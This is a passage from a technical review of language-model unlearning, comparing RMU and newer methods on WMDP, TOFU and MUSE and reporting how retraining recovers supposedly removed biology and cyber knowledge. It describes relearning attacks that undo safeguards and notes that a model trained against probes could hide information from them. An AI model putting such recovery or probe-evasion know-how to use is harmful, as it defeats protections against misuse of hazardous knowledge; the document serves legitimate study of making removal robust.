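Let S be the sensitive concept in an answer, R the activation at the last layer, C the text so far and Z the next token. Suppose S shifts the activation by μ along a unit vector v, and random noise with variance τ² also shifts it along v. The unembedding W turns the activation into token scores. If a shift along v adds the same number to every score, the next-token probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The direction v is ε-insensitive if a unit shift along it adds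 the same number to every score, give or take ε.

The theorem gives one bound for the activation and one for the output:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ is normal. Suppose μ is normal with variance 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. The activation then carries at least ½ · log₂(4) = 1 bit about the concept. The next token carries at most 0.01 · 3 = 0.03 natural units, or about 0.043 bits. An attacker who reads the activation could therefore learn at least 23 times as much about the concept as one who reads the next token.

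The first bound depends on the activation and the second on the unembedding, so a model can satisfy both at once. The theorem therefore shows that a model can have such a gap, but not that any particular model does. If S takes only a few separate values, such as the correct one of four options, its entropy power is zero, and the first bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the preceding text, but a transformer computes the same activation every time it reads the same text.

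The theorem does not directly apply to RMU. RMU leaves the unembedding unchanged, so the unembedding is exactly as insensitive to each direction after unlearning as before, and its insensitivity cannot explain why the output changed. The theorem also concerns the activation at the last layer, while RMU disturbs activations about a quarter of the way through the network. By the last layer, the activation is very different, and the theorem does not establish how much of the concept remains in it.

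A similar argument might work if one treated all the layers above the target layer as the decoder. Their weights do not change either, but Dang and colleagues' noise measurements suggest that they respond less to the rest of an activation when RMU's long vector dominates it. No one has derived bounds for this case, which is harder because those layers are not linear.

### An audit by information decomposition

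In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) estimated amounts of information instead of bounding them as the theorem does. They used TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, to measure how well the last layer's activations reveal whether a text belongs to the forget set. The answer is yes or no, so the activations can carry at most one bit of information about it.

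Goel and colleagues used partial information decomposition, which separates the information two sources give about the same question, to compare the activations of the original model with those of the unlearned model. They call information found only in the original model's activations "unlearned knowledge" and information found in both "residual knowledge". By definition, the two add up to all the information about the question in the original model's activations. To estimate residual knowledge, they trained one simple probe on each model and required the two probes to make the same predictions.

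The table gives their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Total in the original model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Simplified version of the same | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
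| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

RMU left the least residual knowledge in this model and in two others, where it left 0.07 and 0.09 bits. But even these values are more than 20 times those of the retrained models.

The totals in the last column should be the same in every row, since all the methods start from the same original model, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. That spread of 0.26 bits is more than three times RMU's residual knowledge. The order of the methods may still be right, because it is the same in all three models, but the individual estimates are too uncertain to certify that a model has forgotten something.

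Also, the audit tests only whether the model recognises that a text belongs to the forget set, which it can do without knowing what the text teaches. If anything, RMU makes that recognition easier, because it trains the model to give such texts unusual activations. RMU's low residual score is therefore hard to interpret.

Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge helps predict whether later fine-tuning can reverse the unlearning. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.71 in the three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text. However, retraining experiments on WMDP suggest that RMU is quite easy to reverse, although it should be the hardest of these methods to reverse if the pattern held everywhere.

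### Further training brings accuracy back

Li and colleagues themselves restored accuracy on the cyber questions by fine-tuning, and later experiments restored it on the biology questions as well. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* trained RMU models on general web text unrelated to the benchmark and then repeated the WMDP test. The models regained close to 100% of the lost accuracy in every case.

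| Model and subject | Original (%) | After RMU (%) | After further training (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, cyber | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 | 102% |
| Llama-3-8B, cyber | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 | 100% |

The scores after RMU are below 25% because the models often gave no valid answer, which counted as wrong. Part of the rise is therefore just the models giving valid answers again. But even if only the rise above 25% is counted, the recovered share is still between 95% and 102%.

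Very little training can restore most of the accuracy that unlearning removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites an earlier experiment in which training an RMU model on five samples from outside the forget set raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%. The original model had scored 64.4%, so the training recovered 94% of the lost accuracy. Five samples can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the network.

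These are clear cases, but after longer training on hazardous texts, the recovered share does not show whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it from those texts. Measuring how quickly accuracy returns does not solve this, because nobody knows how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose the training data had given 1949 instead. If unlearning removes this fact completely, the final weights should not depend on which year the model originally learned. In symbols, for an unlearning method U, original weights θ and correct answer Y,

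I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone to guess the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V, and compare it with that of the original model after the same training.

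Suppose the facts are the years of historical events. T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and V includes Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975. Learning the first date does not help anyone work out the second. If the unlearned model gives the second date correctly after training on the first, the second date must have remained in its weights after unlearning. Training on T can expose it because unlearning suppressed both facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for one also undoes it for the other.

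Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

Suppose V contains 100 four-option questions. After training on T, the original model answers 80 correctly. The unlearned model answers 30 correctly before this training and 72 after it. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. The training closes 42 points of the 50-point gap between 30 and 80, so the recovered share is 84%. A model that knew nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, so its recovery rate would still be about 31%.

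They ran the test mainly on Llama-3-8B and used three unlearning methods, which were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned came from 20th-century history, MMLU and WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered the 3,260 biology and cyber questions down to 785 that share little information. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, so the model could not pass by forgetting the facts in only one format.

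For all three methods and all three sets of facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% when the model had lost no more than 5% of its other accuracy to unlearning. The recovery rate differs from the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. In the example above, a recovery rate of 88% would mean about 70 correct answers and 81% of the lost accuracy recovered. The margin of error on each accuracy is about five and a half points, too small to change the conclusion. The test also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released.

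Deeb and Roger also tried stronger unlearning on the historical dates, weakening RMU's retain loss until accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, which is chance. Accuracy on the held-out dates still returned to a high level after retraining, so RMU can evidently ruin a model's general abilities without removing the facts it targets.

### Checks on the held-out test

The test is useful only if it detects hidden knowledge and gives no false positives when the knowledge is absent. Deeb and Roger checked both using a list of invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen the list, trained it on some of the names, and tested it on the others. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, only a little above chance, so the training had taught it almost nothing about the held-out names.

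For the opposite check, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half, so the facts in the first half could not have disappeared. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten names and was 82% on the names the model was meant to keep. After retraining, accuracy on the forgotten names rose to 83%.

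When the researchers taught a model the list of birth years by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was unexpectedly low for gradient ascent with a retain loss and for training on wrong answers. It was below 35%, close to what guessing would give, so these methods may have removed the facts. With RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so later training can reverse it more easily than it can reverse knowledge from the original training. They tested only one set of facts learned by fine-tuning, and the cause could also be that random dates are unconnected to anything else the model knows. Either way, the result is a reason to be careful with TOFU, where models also learn the facts by fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU may fail on knowledge of viruses or computer attacks, which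 models acquire in their original training. Goel and colleagues' audit has this limitation, which may help explain why RMU did so well in it.

A low recovery rate would not prove that a method had removed the knowledge. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might leave the others hidden. The test also works only for separate facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another, and some hazardous abilities are more like skills than lists of facts.

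### Relearning from loosely related text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten material to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on loosely related public text could restore the knowledge. For WMDP, they used general information on related topics and checked that it contained no direct answer to any test question. They then gave the models 70 questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10.

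After gradient ascent, the average grade was 1.27. After further training on the public text, it was 6.2, close to the original model's grade. In a second experiment, they unlearned Zephyr-7B by training only small added matrices:

| Method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
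| Negative preference optimization | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

These grades measure the quality of a reply, which is not the same as its factual accuracy. The unlearned models wrote near-gibberish, so some of the improvement must come from writing sensible English again. Related articles can also help a model guess better, even if they do not contain the answer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that specific facts survived than Deeb and Roger's test, though it better represents what someone with the weights could try.

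RMU behaved differently from the other methods. Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore an RMU model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions but could not effectively get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

Researchers used lists of first names to study why training on related text can bring back unlearned knowledge. They had a model memorise lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. When they trained it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" again, although the new text never showed that name after "Anthony". The pair came back in 100% of the tests when it had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. The unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the link between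 them, and the pair was easier to restore when that link was stronger.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that relearning works best with text related to the forgotten material. In the same experiment, training on female names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish did so in 9%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), however, finds that topical relevance plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure explains more. If so, some unlearning methods may suppress a text's structure as much as its topic, and harmless text with the same structure can undo the suppression.

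### When a test teaches the answers

The main challenge to these findings comes from *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, which argues that a test can put new information into a model and then count it as knowledge the model had kept. The researchers demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known anything about TOFU's fictional authors because it was released before TOFU existed. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

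The model had no old knowledge to recover, so an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed. The paper attributes the rise to patterns shared by the questions. Another possible cause is that the set has ten questions for each author. If the researchers separated an author's questions when they divided the set, the model could have learned something about that author from one question and used it to answer another. In either case, TOFU's questions are not independent enough for this kind of test.

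The form of the text also affects how quickly a model relearns. The researchers unlearned WMDP biology from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using ordinary documents. They then retrained each model on harmless biology in each form. Accuracy usually returned after fewer samples when the retraining text had the same form as the unlearning text. A model may therefore seem to resist relearning only because it was retrained on text in a different form.

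The task used to measure knowledge can even change which method looks better. In one set of experiments, researchers looked for the shortest prompt that made a model give the correct answer, and counted a success if that prompt was short enough. When the model only had to assign the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, RMU and negative preference optimization both reduced the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be the most probable of all tokens, both reduced it a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate, but negative preference optimization raised it above the original model's.

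For written answers, they also divided the length of the answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. A high ratio means that most of the answer comes from the model rather than the prompt. RMU halved the median ratio for biology, from 2.50 to 1.25, and lowered it for cybersecurity from 3.00 to 1.83. For chemistry, which RMU had not targeted, it stayed at 1.67. By this measure, RMU makes hazardous answers harder to produce and does not affect chemistry, a more favourable result than the letter tests gave.

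The paper recommends that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and test several forms of answer. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise finds that the field has no unified standard and relies on proxies.

### Which findings survive

The objection matters least for the experiments that trained on general web text or only a handful of samples. Such training can restore a model's ability to answer questions, but it is very unlikely to teach it hundreds of specialised answers in biology and cybersecurity. RMU models returned to almost exactly their original accuracy, which is hard to explain unless most of the underlying knowledge was still in the network.

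Deeb and Roger's main result also holds up well. They chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, and their check with random birth years shows that retraining adds very little when the facts are independent. Their WMDP questions are less certain to be independent, and a model might regain some accuracy through better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues' model trained on filtered data gives a rough idea of how much. If an original model scored 65% in biology, the filtered model's 39.9% would correspond to a recovery rate of about 61%, compared with observed rates of at least 88%.

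Results that depend on training with related material are weaker evidence that the knowledge is still in the network. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their decoders on most of the answers in the set, and Hu and colleagues trained on text related to the questions. Both experiments show that unlearned models can produce more than their ordinary output suggests, but neither cleanly separates what the model kept from what the training added. Running the same procedure on a model that had never learned the subject could strengthen either result.

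Attempts to recover the knowledge without retraining the model have had mixed success. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, altering the prompts raised an RMU model's accuracy only to about chance, but in other studies, editing activations restored much of the lost accuracy.

It is less clear how much of its ability to write full hazardous answers an RMU model can regain. Hu and colleagues could not restore its sentence completions, and written answers were also harder to obtain in the test with short prompts. The decoder results suggest the opposite. A failed attempt at recovery is weak evidence of removal, because a different attempt might succeed. A single success shows that the knowledge was still there, provided the attempt added no new information. Several experiments have succeeded in this way for the knowledge tested by WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so RMU mostly suppresses that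 knowledge rather than removing it.

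## Methods designed to make removal last

Most of the knowledge that WMDP tests remains in the weights after RMU, and a little further training can make it usable again. Since 2025, several groups have tried to design unlearning methods that withstand such retraining. Most start from an explanation of why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. A common explanation is that ordinary unlearning mainly changes parts of the model used for many different texts. Other researchers instead control what a model learns in the first place.

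### Damage that retraining repairs

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang blame the reversal of unlearning on the harm it does to the rest of the model. For *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (September 2025), they carried out 50 unlearning runs. In each run, they recorded the WMDP accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then retrained the model. Retraining never raised accuracy above the recorded level. It could usually reverse the later forgetting, but not the forgetting achieved before the damage began.

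They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so the exact figure may not apply to other models. Deeb and Roger had allowed about 5% damage in their retraining test, which would explain why so much of the knowledge came back.

To see where the damage comes from, Sondej and Yang computed the weight update that makes a small Llama model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France. It had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but only about 0.1 with updates for distant facts, such as that salt contains sodium. A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact itself, the concept of a capital, or the habit of answering after the word "is". If the concept was lost, retraining the model on other capitals restores it, and the fact about France returns too.

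### Projecting out a shared component

The spread from one fact to another follows from how training changes a weight matrix. For a single token, the update is

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

where a is the activation entering the matrix, g is the gradient at its output and η is the step size. The update changes the matrix's output for any other activation x by −η · (a·x) · g. If a and x point in similar directions, forgetting one fact also changes the other.

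Suppose the French fact has the activation a = (2, 1, 0) and the Spanish one b = (2, 0, 1). The first entry stands for what they share, the idea of a capital, and the other two stand for the countries. Then

a·a = 4 + 1 = 5

a·b = 4

so an update meant for the French fact changes the output for the Spanish one 80% as much. Now let m = (1, 0, 0) be the shared direction, and project it out of a:

a − (a·m)·m = (2, 1, 0) − 2·(1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

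The result has a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b, so the update still affects the French fact but not the Spanish one. It is only a fifth as strong, but a larger step can make up for that.

The example also shows why such a change should last. The projected update changed only the weights attached to the second entry. Retraining on the Spanish fact produces an update proportional to (2, 0, 1), which leaves those weights unchanged.

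In a real model, each activation contains many shared components, and nobody knows their directions in advance. Sondej and Yang treat whatever is common across texts as irrelevant to any particular fact. They find it with principal component analysis, which looks for the direction in which a collection of activations varies most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations or CIR, works as follows:

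1. Run the forget texts forward and backward through the model. For each trained MLP matrix, record the activations that enter it and the gradients that arrive at its output.
2. Compute the mean and the principal components of both collections.
3. On the next pass through the forget texts, project the mean direction and the leading components out of every activation and gradient. The main settings are 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
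4. Multiply what remains to obtain the weight update, and optionally train on some retain text.
5. Recompute the components after each pass, because they drift as the model changes.

A simpler approach would be to leave alone the individual weights that matter for other facts. But each update is the product of an activation and a gradient, so the damage runs along whole rows and columns of the matrix. In the Paris example, blocking whole rows and columns lowered the ratio of unwanted to wanted forgetting from 33% to 5%. Projection goes further because a single entry usually helps represent several concepts.

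Sondej and Yang also changed the loss, because a model can lower the cosine similarity in the circuit-breaker loss by adding a long vector and removing nothing. Suppose the old activation is (3, 1) and training adds the perpendicular vector (−3, 9). The new activation is (0, 10), and the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.32. The dot product stays at 10, so a loss based on the dot product gives no reward for the addition. For an MLP whose output was m_old before unlearning and is m_new now, their loss is

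MLP-breaking loss = max(0, m_new · m_old) / average ‖m_old‖²

They apply it to the MLP outputs before these are added to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it worked best in layers 6 to 12.

### How much CIR removes

For the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang used a filtered subset of WMDP and set aside 112 biology and 165 cyber questions for the final comparison. GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences stating the fact behind each question, and three sentences per question made up the forget set. After unlearning, they retrained the model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

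Training with CIR stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, neither circuit breakers nor gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so these two methods were allowed to raise the loss by 3%. CIR still lowered accuracy after retraining by 80 times as much as the better of the two in biology, and by 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the older methods had almost no effect. If one method lowered accuracy by half a point, for example, a 15-point reduction would be 30 times as large.

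One search for the best layers allowed 0.5% damage and used no retain training. With the circuit-breaker loss alone, cyber accuracy after retraining was 57.2%. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7%, and then switching to the MLP-breaking loss lowered it to 37.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from CIR's projections. Raising CIR's damage limit to 1% hardly lowered accuracy after retraining any further, as the paper's explanation predicts. The unlearning runs took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

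These tests are easier than the one Li and colleagues set. RMU is trained on papers and must generalise to unseen questions, whereas CIR's forget set restates the answers to the test questions. The results therefore show that a developer can remove a known list of facts quite durably, but not that they can remove a whole subject. Securing a model against misuse would require a far longer list, which Sondej and Yang expect to take experts a lot of work.

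The test sets are also small. They hold a fifth of 112 and 165 questions, or about 22 and 33, so one question changes the score by three to five percentage points. Finally, the facts may survive in other languages. The update for the English sentence about Paris had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the German update, but only 0.16 with the Russian and 0.04 with the Portuguese. Those figures are for ordinary updates, and more selective ones might carry over even less.

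### Dominant and minor directions

Zeguan Xiao and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by tracking how activations changed during unlearning and retraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), they split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set into principal components. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning by gradient ascent mostly moved the activations along the dominant components.

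They then measured how much of each movement retraining reversed. For a component v,

recovery ratio = ((h_unlearned − h_retrained) · v) / ((h_unlearned − h_original) · v)

If an activation's value along component v is 10 in the original model, 4 after unlearning and 9.5 after retraining, then retraining has reversed 5.5/6, or 92%, of the change. This share was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. Dominant components carry what many texts have in common, so retraining on almost any text on the subject restores them.

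Xiao and colleagues support this with an approximate formula for the recovery after T steps of retraining:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the component and k is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. Retraining that reverses 95% of the change along the dominant component reverses only 3% of the change along the minor one. With 100 times as many steps, however, the minor component would also reach 95%. By this formula the protection makes recovery expensive but not impossible. They argue that even long retraining would fail in practice, because the gradients along minor components differ from text to text and average out. The analysis also assumes that training changes the model only slightly.

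Their method, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, removes the dominant part of an activation before computing the loss. If P(h) is the activation h without the mean direction and the leading components, RMU's forget loss becomes

forget loss = mean over tokens of ‖P(h_updated) − c·u‖²

Moving h along a dominant component no longer changes P(h), so it can't reduce the loss. Training must instead change the representations of hazardous text along the minor components. For the MLP-breaking loss, MCU applies P to both the old and the new outputs. A developer can combine MCU with CIR, because MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the resulting update.

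The table shows their WMDP-Cyber results on Llama-3.1-8B, with retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. The last column is the removed share calculated from the accuracy after retraining, so it includes only removal that lasted.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Cyber after unlearning (%) | Cyber after retraining (%) | Lasting removed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | – |
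| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 9% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 11% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 22% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 44% |
| MLP-breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 6% |
| MLP-breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 17% |
| MLP-breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 63% |
| MLP-breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 80% |

Adding MCU to RMU makes little difference by itself, but it doubles the lasting removal when CIR is already in use. A likely reason is that a weight update depends on the activation entering the matrix as well as on the loss. CIR removes the shared part of that activation, which MCU leaves in place. The best combination kept accuracy within about seven points of chance after retraining and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point.

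Xiao and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the rise in accuracy during retraining. Adding MCU to the MLP-breaking loss with CIR cut that rise from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of this improvement comes from the models' different starting scores. Without MCU, the unlearned model started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its rise was a return to chance. MCU lowered the score after retraining by 5.6 points.

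A control experiment supports this explanation. It used the best combination but projected out the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after retraining was then 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, about the same as with CIR alone, so removing arbitrary directions is evidently not enough.

In biology, the best combination scored 26.4% after retraining, compared with 64.0% for the original model and 29.7% without MCU. Removing two components gave a score of 36.7%, worse than without MCU, while removing four gave 24.3%. Because the score varied this much with the number of components removed, the three-point improvement is weak evidence for MCU. The cyber results varied less, between 31.3% and 33.3%. Xiao and colleagues report that MCU also reduced the rise in accuracy in a Gemma and a Qwen model.

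### Training against probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues (September 2026) had found that free-text decoders could read forgotten answers from the activations of unlearned models. Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression or PARS, makes such decoders part of the training. A decoder at each of several layers learns to reconstruct the forget texts from the activations as well as it can. The model then trains to make the decoders fail, using the loss

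total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average decoder loss

The decoder loss is low when the text is easy to read from the activations. PARS subtracts this loss from its objective, so training pushes it up. The forget loss is negative preference optimization, which acts on outputs, so PARS works on both outputs and activations. It doesn't need a target vector or a list of directions to remove.

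They tested PARS on two benchmarks. For TOFU, which uses fictional authors, they placed decoders at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights. For MUSE-News, in which a model has to forget BBC news articles, they used layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B. The table shows scores before and after 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores mean that the model reveals less.

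| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE-News, verbatim text | MUSE-News, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Negative preference optimization | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| Simplified version of the same | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | – | – |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS has a clear advantage only in verbatim recall of news articles. After retraining, negative preference optimization with a smoothed loss, a method designed to resist retraining, scored 41.3, and PARS scored 35% lower. The paper's text gives the reduction as 61%, which does not match its table. For knowledge of the articles, the difference is about 10%, and on TOFU, PARS and plain negative preference optimization score about the same after retraining. On MUSE-News, accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep was 40 to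 43 for all methods, well below the original model's 55.2.

The retraining set came from the forget set, so these scores partly measure new learning. After retraining, the model unlearned with the simplified method reproduced more text verbatim than the original model had. PARS also has no published results on WMDP, and Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that success on TOFU may not carry over to it.

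Training against a probe has another weakness. The decoders are single matrices at four layers, so a model can evade them by storing the information in a form they cannot decode or at a layer they do not cover. On TOFU, a standard test of whether a model has seen a text gave scores of −1.8 for the original model, −3.1 to −6.3 for the other unlearned models, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the low score as better forgetting. But a model that had never seen the texts would probably not assign them such low probability, so the score may reveal which texts the developer tried to remove. PARS added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two, and needed up to 50% more memory.

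### Smoothing, restricting and staging updates

Another way to resist retraining is to make the loss flat around the unlearned weights, so that small changes to them have little effect. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025; ICLR 2026) presented PRISM, which minimises the worst forget loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. This is approximately the ordinary forget loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient, so training favours weights where the gradient is small. PRISM also pushes hazardous activations into a region that a probe classifies as harmless, and removes the part of each forget update that lies along the retain gradient. Its main retraining tests used the Harry Potter books. After 50 steps on 100 samples, an RMU model's score for verbatim recall rose from 0.4 to 91.9, while PRISM's stayed below 0.1. But after 100 steps,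 PRISM's score for knowledge of the books had risen from zero to 37.5, slightly above the 32.3 for negative preference optimization with a retain loss. PRISM evidently delays the return of knowledge more than it prevents it. On WMDP, Xiao and colleagues found that smoothing the loss gave inconsistent gains and often reduced general ability.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce a forerunner of CIR that updates a weight only if its unlearning gradient and retain gradient have the same sign. If the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and the retain gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), MUDMAN leaves the second weight unchanged. It computes the unlearning gradient from a second copy of the model, which it repeatedly retrains on the forget set. The idea is that ordinary unlearning soon makes the hazardous circuits inactive, so the gradients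 no longer identify them, and retraining the copy reactivates them. The method worked best when it changed only the first matrix of each MLP, W₁, which can switch off a key altogether, whereas RMU mainly acts through W₂. MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also simulates retraining, by 40%, but Sondej and colleagues had removed TAR's first stage for the comparison. Their largest model had about 1 billion weights, and they did not separate the facts used for retraining from those in the test.

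In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) remove knowledge in stages. They suspect that ordinary unlearning suppresses all the facts through one shared mechanism. Layered Unlearning divides the facts at random into groups A, B and C. It first removes A while preserving B and C, then removes A and B while preserving C, and finally removes all three. This should make the model learn several separate mechanisms. On Zephyr-7B, retraining on multiple-choice questions from C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26% after the layered version. Retraining on plain text raised it to 50% and 36%. The protection works in only one direction, since retraining on A raised accuracy on C to 50% in the layered model and 45% in the ordinary one. Because the groups are random, anyone with a broad collection of texts on the subject would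 probably have material from A to retrain on. The method also scales poorly, because the model has to learn to distinguish every pair of groups.

### Changing what the model learns

All these methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its original training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, so the models never learned most of that knowledge. The filter combined a list of technical terms with a trained classifier, which meant it took little enough computation to apply to a whole pretraining set. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects than models pretrained on ordinary data.

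They then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. This is a much harder test than the ones CIR and MCU have passed. Sondej and Yang retrained their models on only about 90 biology facts and 130 cyber facts, so their results don't show what would happen after hundreds of millions of tokens. Filtered models also have little hazardous knowledge in their weights to recover, so any they gain in such a test is mostly newly learned.

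These filtering results may not carry over to cybersecurity. Hacking depends heavily on programming and on reasoning about how software behaves, and a developer cannot filter out training data on these without ruining the model for ordinary work, whereas facts about particular pathogens are easier to leave out.

Like other forms of removal, filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, such as search results. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers complement filtering in this case. This is probably because circuit breakers respond to what a text is about, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. But fine-tuning can undo circuit breakers, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

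Filtering also requires training the model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that starts from an existing model. They first trained a model with unwanted knowledge to imitate the outputs of a model that had never had it, which is an ideal target for output training. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, so matching those outputs is not enough when training starts from the old weights.

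When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random weights to imitate an unlearned model, it learned the model's useful behaviour but not the suppressed knowledge, because the outputs it copied no longer contained that knowledge. Training a new student this way, known as distillation, takes a lot of computation. They therefore add noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which destroys part of what its weights store, and train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise should erase more of the hidden knowledge but take more training to repair. They report that this method, called UNDO, also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand.
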